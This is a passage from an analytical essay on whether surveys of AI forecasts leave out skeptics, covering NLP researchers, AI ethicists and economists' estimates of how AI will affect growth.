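Two years after Bender and Koller's paper, the field was split almost evenly on its main claim. A larger share, 67%, agreed that models could understand language if they also learned from images or other data, as one might expect if respondents found the octopus argument at least partly convincing.

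The even split may partly reflect who replied. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only about 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. Among American respondents, 61% thought that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. Reweighting the answers to match the ACL's membership would lower the overall figure from 51% to about 46%. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and reweighting by country wouldn't correct for that.

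The answers on scaling are more relevant to the question of missing skeptics. Respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed scaling could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only about one in six did. The doubters were still in the field and answered the survey, but they underestimated how many others agreed with them. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models may not have reflected what most researchers thought.

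Some of this error probably came from guessing. Respondents chose from five ranges, and people with no idea would tend to choose the middle one, 40–60%. That would pull the averages towards 50%, and all four in the table are close to it. But guessing can't explain all of the error. Exactly half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, so a guess in the middle would have been correct, yet the average guess was at least 12 points too low. Respondents evidently thought their field was keener on scale, and less keen on linguistics, than it was.

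Mistakes like this can affect what people publish. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important if she thinks reviewers won't value it. If doubters wrongly believe they are a small minority, they have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes the belief look true to other doubters.

However, 58% of respondents thought that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought that recent work on large models was a significant step toward it. The statement about scaling was also extreme, because agreeing with it meant believing that existing techniques would solve practically every important problem. A researcher could reject it and still expect AGI within 20 years from a mixture of scale and new ideas.

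### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after the survey. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that the people in the survey had sounded like "nutcases". He recalled thinking that one side was completely crazy for believing that scaling would lead to general intelligence, and he brushed it off until ChatGPT came out.

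Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a major conference the following week, someone asked whether it would be the field's last. Colleagues of R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, had dismissed the transformer as a passing fad in 2017. McCoy said that ChatGPT had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics.

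Dugan's fellow students despaired because a method had worked so well that it left them with nothing to do, whereas Winograd and Agre had lost confidence in AI's methods. Dugan said that nobody he knew had quit, although some became cynical and no longer tried very hard. One of Mooney's students considered leaving for industry because the important work seemed to be happening there.

Some doubters didn't change their minds. Bender told Quanta that she considered the field's shift toward chatbots "a dead end". Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, said she wasn't worried about the future of NLP because she didn't think anyone had solved the problem of language. Their doubts hadn't excluded them from the field. Rogers was then editor-in-chief of the system that reviews papers for the ACL's conferences, and Bender was the society's president in 2024.

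Some criticism did become harder to produce. Rogers had considered building another test for language models but stopped seeing the point after GPT-3, because OpenAI owned the model and the work felt like unpaid product testing. Choi spent much of 2024 studying what the models couldn't do, and said that some people had reacted to her multiplication results as if she had "hurt their baby". She thought the work was important but didn't want to be known only as a naysayer, and she has since moved mostly to other problems. Both stayed in AI, but they wrote less criticism of language models than they could have.

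### Whether doubt came before the field

If these fields contain many doubters, they may have attracted people who already disbelieved in AI, or their training may have produced the disbelief. Bender's doubt looks more like a product of training. The octopus argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning that linguists learn as students, and someone who had learned it would naturally ask whether a program that predicts text has access to both. She had no need to flee AI to become a linguist, so she isn't one of the skeptics missing from AI. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long reply to her paper by Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, notes that the paper won an award at the ACL's own conference.

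Van Rooij and colleagues suggest another explanation in their history of AI and cognitive science. Early AI had two aims, which Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, described as making computers do smart things and using them to find out how people think. Psychologists published in AI journals into the 1990s. AI researchers then concentrated on the first aim, and by around 2000 the two fields had largely separated. Someone who wanted to know how children learn words would probably have ended up in cognitive science, whatever they thought about AGI.

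Working in these fields might have made people more skeptical. People who spend their careers studying how children learn words know how much about the mind is still unexplained, and may doubt that engineers could reproduce it by accident. Their doubt could reflect real expertise, or it could be an occupational bias if they assume that a machine has to work like a mind to do what a mind does.

Training can't fully explain people's views, because people with similar training disagree. In the 2022 survey, Americans and Europeans differed by 30 points even though they all studied language with computers, though European departments may teach the subject differently. Kallini told Quanta Magazine that when she was an undergraduate at Princeton, her adviser and professors she admired elsewhere took opposite sides in the argument about language models. A student's opinion may depend on which professor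 she happens to work with.

The clearest career moves in Quanta's interviews are from academic NLP to AI companies. Samuel Bowman, then a professor at New York University, checked the results that other researchers submitted to a popular set of tests. He noticed that more and more of the best results came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale, and he became convinced that very capable general systems were coming. He now works at Anthropic. Michael moved to Scale AI, where he heads a safety laboratory. He describes himself as an alignment researcher, someone who tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

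Moves like Bowman's can make a university field more skeptical even if no one changes their mind. About 56 of the 327 respondents in 2022 believed that scaling could solve practically any important problem. If 20 of them had joined companies and stopped publishing, support would have fallen from 17% to 12% in a second survey of the remaining people, and the companies would have had more believers.

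These interviews can't show how common such moves are. Quanta chose 19 people who could tell the story of the field, so it was unlikely to include, say, a linguist who lost interest in computers in 2015 and became a schoolteacher. The interviews also don't show what most cognitive scientists, who never worked on language models, believed when they chose their subject.

They also don't show how many linguists or cognitive scientists doubt that AGI will arrive within two decades. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers included a question about whether AI was making progress toward AGI, but not about when AGI would arrive. The impression that these fields lean toward doubt comes mainly from prominent skeptics such as Bender, Marcus and van Rooij. Someone who had heard only from Hofstadter and Bergen would probably think the fields leaned the other way.

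## AI ethics: doubts about the focus on future catastrophe

Outside linguistics, Bender is best known for a paper about the harm language models do. It belongs to AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination and bad working conditions. Many people in this field object to the attention that future catastrophe gets. Some doubt that AGI is near, and some doubt that it would be catastrophic. Often, though, they argue that present harms should come first, however likely a catastrophe is. A survey of probabilities can record those doubts, but not this view about priorities.

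### The parrots paper and what followed

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning. The largest models had grown from 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 1.57 trillion in about two years.

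Much of the paper is about who is harmed by this growth. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person emits in 57 years. Rising seas will probably cover the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Bender and colleagues also argue that text from the internet overrepresents dominant views, including racist ones, and that developers collect far more of it than they can document. The paper recommends considering environmental impact and financial cost before building a model, and looking for research directions that don't depend on model size.

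The paper repeats Bender's argument that a model trained on text doesn't understand it. Most of the harms it describes don't depend on that argument. A model that understood everything could still use a lot of energy, and the better a model writes, the more likely its text is to mislead people. A reader could accept the paper's whole case about harm and still expect AGI in 2030.

The four authors submitted the paper in October 2020, according to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in Science for the People. Timnit Gebru was then a leader of Google's ethics research team. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and she left that December. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Time describes two strands in DAIR's work,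 one on the badly paid workers the tech industry depends on, many of them in poorer countries, and the other on the ideologies of people trying to build AGI.

Gebru is an ambiguous case of a missing skeptic. Her time at Google ended in a dispute over her criticism, so a poll of the company's staff would have missed her, but she stayed in AI research. A survey of the field would reach her only if it included the ethics conferences.

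*The AI Con* (2025), a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, expresses more of the doubts that surveys ask about. Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term. They think that people who promise superintelligence will save us and people who fear it will kill us both wrongly assume that companies are on the way to building it. They therefore doubt this route to catastrophe, but they also think that the products sold as AI already do serious damage.

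### Why a ranking isn't a probability

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote two prominent people ranking AI's dangers. An interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about harms such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about Gebru's concerns, he said that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

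Tegmark's remark is true of anything that could kill everyone, including an asteroid, so we can't use it to decide how much effort to put into preventing human extinction from AI. That depends partly on how likely extinction is and whether the effort would help, and partly on values.

Suppose two researchers agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a certain budget would reduce the chance to 0.99%, saving 800,000 lives on average. The same budget could instead fix medical software that will otherwise certainly kill 10,000 patients, most of them Black. One researcher would reduce the risk of extinction because that saves more lives on average. The other would fix the software because she thinks victims of an injustice have a stronger claim than people who would benefit from a tiny reduction in a shared risk. Neither is mistaken about AI, and both would answer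 1% if surveyed on the chance of extinction, so their answers would not show that they disagree about what to fund.

Some disputes about priority depend on facts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument", which holds that worrying about existential risk takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This claim about cause and effect could be false.

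Conference papers offer a partial test. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's total. They overtook ethics papers, which also rose, from 318 to 1,213, or from about 4.6% to 6%.

That is some evidence against the distraction argument, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Papers also don't measure money or political attention. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, note that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. The companies might have cut those teams anyway. Even if all these facts were settled, the two researchers in the example would still disagree.

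A pollster could record their disagreement by asking people to divide an imaginary budget between problems as well as to estimate probabilities. The survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern came closer to this than most surveys.

### Whether ethicists are missing from surveys

Titotal's explanation for the shortage of doubters among safety leaders is that many doubters call themselves ethicists instead. This combines a claim about what ethicists believe with a claim about which surveys reach them.

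Ethicists may well be more doubtful about AGI than other researchers, but the evidence for this is mostly well-known individuals like Bender. Confirming it would take a survey that asked ethicists when they expect AGI. Their papers can't settle the question, because someone can study biased hiring software without having any opinion on AGI.

The claim about surveys is easier to test. It is surely right about a summit on existential security, but it is much less convincing for surveys of published AI authors, since Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences. The four machine learning conferences published 3,307 papers on safety or ethics. Only 2,119 safety papers appeared anywhere outside the ethics conferences, so at least 1,188 of the 3,307 must be about ethics. AI Impacts takes its invitation list partly from the same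 four conferences, so it could have invited the people who wrote those ethics papers.

These may not be the ethicists titotal had in mind. Of the 4,226 ethics papers in the study, 949 are mainly about privacy and 883 about whether algorithms allocate things like loans fairly. Much of that work is mathematical, and its authors may think about AGI much as their colleagues in machine learning do. Only 58 papers are mainly about labor and data work, and 27 about surveillance and policing. The other third of ethics papers appeared at three specialist conferences. AI Impacts doesn't invite people on the strength of those papers, as Margaret Mitchell complained. (She was also one of the four authors of the parrots paper, under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell.)

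Whether a survey of safety researchers is missing ethicists also depends on what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. By that definition Gebru is a safety researcher, and a survey of the field that left her out would clearly be incomplete. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition. A pollster who follows that usage may therefore leave ethicists out of the sample.

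### Who writes papers with whom

A survey that recruits through personal contacts could miss ethicists even if it used the broad definition. Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled each paper as safety or ethics if it used only that field's terms and as mixed if it used both, then labeled authors in the same way based on their papers.

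Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, the figure would have been about 51%. Of safety researchers' collaborators, 73.5% also worked on safety, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborators also worked on ethics.

Part of this gap comes from the method. The study labels people by their papers, so two people who have only published together will always have the same label. Researchers also tend to write with people who study the same thing, so robotics and machine translation might look just as separate. The study doesn't compare this gap with the gap between any other pair of fields.

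The 83.1% figure also doesn't show how many people work on both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were labeled mixed. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every collaboration was within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. The mixed label is broad, because a safety researcher could get it by using a single ethics term. But even if half of the mixed authors don't really belong to both fields, about a quarter of all authors with at least two papers do.

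Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps it takes to get from one author to another through shared papers. Within five steps, a researcher could reach the following share of people:

| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each field | 16.9% |

If the labels had been random, 21.5% of the cross-field pairs would have had such a connection, so there is a real gap. But it is modest, because ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Ethics seems to be a loose collection of groups. A pollster who asked safety researchers to suggest ethicists would reach some ethicists but probably miss whole groups that the safety researchers had never met.

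### What safety researchers work on

Most published AI safety research is not about extinction, though ethicists sometimes describe the field as preoccupied with it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found in searches up to November 2023. They sorted the risks into eight types, of which the most common was "noise and outliers". This type includes problems such as a classifier failing because its training examples are mislabeled. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh adds that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction.

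The search terms explain some of this breadth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians were making methods robust to outliers long before people worried about superintelligence. The review also excluded online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, so peer-reviewed papers are a poor place to look for their work.

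Silva and Oduro got a similar result with a much narrower definition of safety and more recent papers. They were surprised to find that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. They conclude that safety researchers write little about the catastrophes they warn of. That doesn't follow, because a paper's topic can differ from its author's motive. The largest group, with 761 papers, was about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Someone might study this to catch a model that is planning to deceive people, or to find out why a model rejects loan applications, and the abstract may look the same in both cases.

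AI ethics and AI safety also share tools. The Edinburgh Futures Institute credits researchers in "responsible AI", a field close to AI ethics, with developing red-teaming for AI, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is now the second-largest topic among the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study.

A survey of people who publish safety papers might include many who seldom think about extinction, so its results could differ quite a bit from those of a survey of safety leaders. Readers need to know which group a pollster asked, because "most AI safety researchers believe" could refer to either.

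### Whether money produces belief

Some ethicists attribute belief in AI catastrophe to funding. Gebru argued in Wired in 2022 that wealthy supporters of effective altruism had steered research toward speculative dangers. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, describe how this could work. They argue that online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* (a book about the dangers of advanced AI), discusses it online, and then takes a job at a company that builds language models. Large donations helped to expand the AI safety community, notably in 2022 from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed.

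Their list includes forecasting. This matters because forecasts may strengthen the belief they were supposed to test if the people who run the projects and read the results already expect AGI soon.

But money could also increase the share of believers in safety surveys without changing anyone's mind, by letting people who already feared AI work on AI safety full time. The example of the imaginary student doesn't show which explanation is right, because the reader never learns what she would have believed without the club.

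The timing is ambiguous too. The Future Fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in late 2022, and the number of safety papers then rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. His grants may still have contributed, since research takes time to publish. But ChatGPT had just appeared, and the British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, so researchers had other reasons to enter the field.

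The survey of AI authors is better evidence that funding doesn't fully explain why so many people think a catastrophe is possible, though funding may explain why some spend their careers studying one. Even authors who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, and few of them can have depended on safety grants.

Critics of AI safety have incentives too. DAIR began with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Anyone who had written a book called *The AI Con* would find it awkward to say a year later that the technology works, and doing so would disappoint their readers. An ethicist could reasonably answer that safety researchers have far more money behind them. The distortion may be larger on their side for that reason, but critics are still subject to it.

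The same goes for explanations based on ideology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they trace back to eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* uses this history to explain how AGI became a leading goal in AI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative about the people it covers. Even if the history is right, it explains why some people wanted AGI but not whether they can build it. It is still a reason to give their agreement less weight, because people who got an idea from the same source didn't reach it independently.

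Funders could test fairly cheaply whether grants make people more worried about AI. They could ask all applicants for safety grants to estimate the risk from AI, ask again two years later, and compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the charge is right, the winners' estimates should have risen relative to the others'.

### People who refuse to give a number

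Forecasters who leave out ethicists lose some useful knowledge. In Silva and Oduro's study, 10.5% of ethics papers used studies of people, compared with 1.1% of safety papers, and 4.8% drew on systems already in use, compared with 0.8%. Such research can reveal harms that tests on a model alone would miss. For example, several of the papers found that filters meant to block toxic language harmed speakers of African American English. These researchers would be useful on a panel forecasting how often AI will wrongly deny people jobs or medical care.

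Ethicists can also be good at predicting the industry. In 2021 Bender and colleagues disliked the trend toward larger language models but didn't underestimate it. They expected models to keep growing for as long as larger ones performed better.

Other ethicists may decline to give pollsters a probability of AI catastrophe. They may think "AGI" is too vague for a probability to mean anything, or that nobody has the evidence to calculate one. Some may believe answering would lend respectability to a question they consider a distraction.

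People who say the question is meaningless often sound dismissive, but they haven't claimed that catastrophe is unlikely, so recording them as giving a very low probability would misrepresent their view. Someone who says 0.1% has made a claim that events could count against, and ought to be very surprised if the catastrophe happens.

How a survey counts refusals can change the result a great deal. Suppose a pollster asks 100 ethicists for the chance of catastrophe, and 40 give answers averaging 5% while 60 refuse. Counting the refusals as 0% lowers the average to 2%, while counting them as 100% raises it to 62%. Neither assumption is sensible, but leaving the 60 out brings back non-response bias.

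Some of them might give a high number if asked a different question. Silva and Oduro argue that anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic and that AI systems add to it. A person who agrees could say that an AI catastrophe is already under way while thinking that superintelligence will never exist. Entering zero for her would wrongly suggest that she doesn't consider AI dangerous.

Pollsters should therefore report refusals separately and ask why people refused. More concrete questions would also help, because someone who won't estimate the chance of extinction may be willing to say whether a court will find by 2030 that an AI system discriminated against thousands of job applicants. Kasirzadeh similarly thinks that, on policy, societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

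## Economics: doubts about the effect of AI on growth

Economists are more used to giving numbers than AI ethicists are, and the growth they predict from AI is often small. Ben Casselman of the New York Times writes that economists have often discussed AI's impact with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). But according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers have predicted that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

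An economist who gives a low forecast of AI's effect on growth may be a timeline skeptic or an impact skeptic. Adding economists to a survey about when AGI will arrive would shift the results toward later dates only if many of them are timeline skeptics.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate is in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in April 2024. He estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) over ten years.

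He assumes that AI works by making existing tasks cheaper. A result known as Hulten's theorem then gives the effect on the whole economy as the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average saving on them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces his inputs to two studies. One estimated that about 20% of tasks are "exposed" to AI, and the other that firms could profitably automate about 23% of the exposed tasks. Together they leave 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu's upper estimate of the productivity gain is 0.66%, so the average saving must be about 14%:

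0.20 × 0.23 × 0.143 ≈ 0.0066

The April 2024 draft put AI's total effect over ten years at 0.71%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warns readers not to mistake the total for an annual figure. The blogger would have found 0.71 points a year plausible.

Acemoglu thinks even his figure may be too high, because the early experiments measured savings on tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. The draft accounts for this by lowering the gain to less than 0.55%, which is probably why MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate as roughly 0.05% a year. The MIT article puts the rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. That is more than the rise in productivity,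 presumably because firms would also invest in new equipment.

Someone who expects AGI soon will object first to the 20%, which comes from a 2023 study. AGI would expose far more of the economy. But changing the exposed share alone doesn't make the effect large:

| | Tasks exposed | Exposed tasks worth automating | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
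| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI can do everything, other inputs unchanged | 100% | 23% | 14% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| AI can do everything, and firms use it widely | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 3.4% |

The last row uses invented figures, and the formula becomes unreliable for changes that big. It still shows that a believer in AGI who predicts a large effect must also reject the 23%. Believers may well reject it, since a machine that does a job as well as a person for less money seems worth using almost everywhere. But how many firms will use it within ten years depends on prices, regulation and how quickly managers reorganize work, and AI researchers know no more about these than economists do.

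Economists disagree about adoption even when they start from the same estimates of what AI can do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same source as Acemoglu to identify tasks exposed to AI. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Their range depends on how fast firms adopt AI and how many exposed tasks they can profitably automate.

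Assumptions about AI's capabilities matter more in longer forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer data and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects productivity gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Anyone who expects AGI before 2075 would think this forecast leaves out the most important event of the period.

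### How growth could become explosive

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do. It doesn't describe what happens if AI makes scientific discoveries that create new industries, or if machines build more machines.

Other economists have modeled that. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theoretical models in 2023, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for "explosive growth" in a paper that Karger and colleagues date to 2024. Besiroglu is a research scientist, but he and Erdil argue in the terms of growth economics. In the literature, explosive growth often means about 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate.

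Growth normally stays slow because people are scarce. A factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone won't double its output, since the same workers have to run twice as many machines. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the factory could double its labor along with its machines.

In a very simple model, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including the ones that run AI, and A is the level of technology. If the economy spends a fraction s of its output on new machines, and we ignore wear and tear, K grows at a rate of s × A. With s at 0.2 and A at 0.5, the economy grows by 10% a year, which is fast, but the rate stays steady as long as technology doesn't change.

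If AI also does the research, A rises too. More machines do more research, which improves technology and raises output, and the extra output pays for still more machines. If A doubled to 1, the economy would grow by 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate without limit. For example, if the economy took 20 years to double, then ten, then five, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the practical question is how far growth would accelerate before something stopped it.

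Work that AI can't do could limit growth. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of human labor, and AI makes 90% of that labor unnecessary. The same people could then make at most ten times as much, however cheap everything else became. That gain would be huge, but it would happen only once. This example is a strict version of a problem named after the economist William Baumol, in which the activities that are hardest to improve come to limit the whole economy.

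Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. They think regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of controlling AI might prevent such growth.

Acemoglu could accept all of this and keep his estimate, because he forecasts only ten years and assumes much weaker AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected forecasts of AI's economic effects, thinks most of the dispute comes from different assumptions about AI. He writes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, economists who make the same assumptions about AI should predict similar growth.

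### What economists expect from more capable AI

Karger and colleagues tested this. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they asked economists and others to forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming that AI reached a particular level. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey. Of those, 69 economists and 52 "AI experts" (27 staff of AI companies and 25 policy researchers) met the criteria for inclusion. Another 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part. Trammell, who takes explosive growth seriously, co-wrote the survey.

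The survey set out three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but nobody had to be using AI for it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
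| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an expert a day | Almost all of those that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
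| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports almost the same figure for AI experts, 62%. The question may have moved the two groups' answers closer together, because it told respondents that an earlier panel had expected 48% of experts to choose the moderate scenario and 22% the rapid one. But economists didn't simply copy those numbers, since they gave rapid progress only 14%.

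They expected fairly little growth to come from it. These are the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049:

| Group | Overall | If progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

An economy growing by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. By 2050 the rapid scenario would make the American economy about 25% larger than economists otherwise expect. That would be very good growth by recent standards, but the United States grew slightly faster than 3.5% a year between 1951 and 1973 without AI. No group's median, including that of the AI experts, was close to 30%.

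The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a fairer test of impact skepticism than those for 2025–2029, a period for which economists expected 3.3% growth under rapid progress. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the earlier period would be over before AI reached that level. But the survey didn't ask about growth in the 2030s, so an economist who expected a short boom in that decade, followed by a slowdown, would look like an impact skeptic.

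Economists did expect large effects on work. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expected output per hour of work to grow by 4% a year in 2045–2049, about twice the recent rate. GDP would grow more slowly than output per hour, partly because fewer people would be working.

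These economists are much more clearly impact skeptics about growth than timeline skeptics. On average, they expected about as much AI progress by 2030 as the AI experts did, but much less growth from the most capable AI in the scenarios. The survey can't show how many of them doubt that AGI will arrive within two decades, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance by then might still expect AGI in 2040.

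### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Cunningham was explaining why individual forecasters differ, and averages don't settle that, so Karger and colleagues worked out where the variation in the forecasts came from. They used each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts to estimate how likely that person thought different growth rates were. Then they combined everyone's answers, in effect picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate that economist thought possible.

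The growth rates drawn this way vary for four reasons. This table gives the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that each contributes:

| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
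| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist being very unsure what growth would be even if they knew how capable AI had become, not from disagreement between economists. Their disagreement was nearly all about growth in a given scenario. If Cunningham's claim held for these economists, they should have disagreed more about which scenario will happen than about growth within a scenario, but their disagreement about which scenario will happen was about 50 times smaller.

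The method can detect disagreement about capabilities. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect about 2% growth otherwise. In this example, disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios contributes 3%.

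The real economists gave a different result mainly because they thought rapid progress would change growth so little. The published figures imply that assuming rapid progress raised their average growth forecast for 2025–2029 by only about one percentage point. With an effect that small, two economists can disagree completely about the chance of rapid progress and still make similar growth forecasts. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, that disagreement would have produced a variance of about 0.24, less than the 0.36 that came from disagreement about growth within the scenarios.

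The analysis has a weakness that favors its conclusion. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The analysis counts the effect of that disagreement on growth forecasts as disagreement about growth within a scenario. But the median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were close, at 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress. A rough correction would raise the share due to disagreement about capabilities from 0.3% to perhaps 2%, still far below the share due to disagreement about effects.

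Two economists could also have interpreted "rapid" differently. If one pictured AI that barely meets the description and the other pictured something far beyond it, their disagreement about capabilities might look like one about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little. In their written explanations, the respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

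Cunningham may still be right about the most extreme published forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate is based on AI that affects a fifth of tasks, and the models of explosive growth are based on AI that can do nearly all of them, so much of the gap between their results must come from different assumptions about AI. Hardly anyone in the survey held views as extreme as those models allow. But Aghion and Bunel got a much larger effect than Acemoglu from the same list of exposed tasks, which suggests that the published forecasts also differ in their economics.

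### Economists who didn't answer

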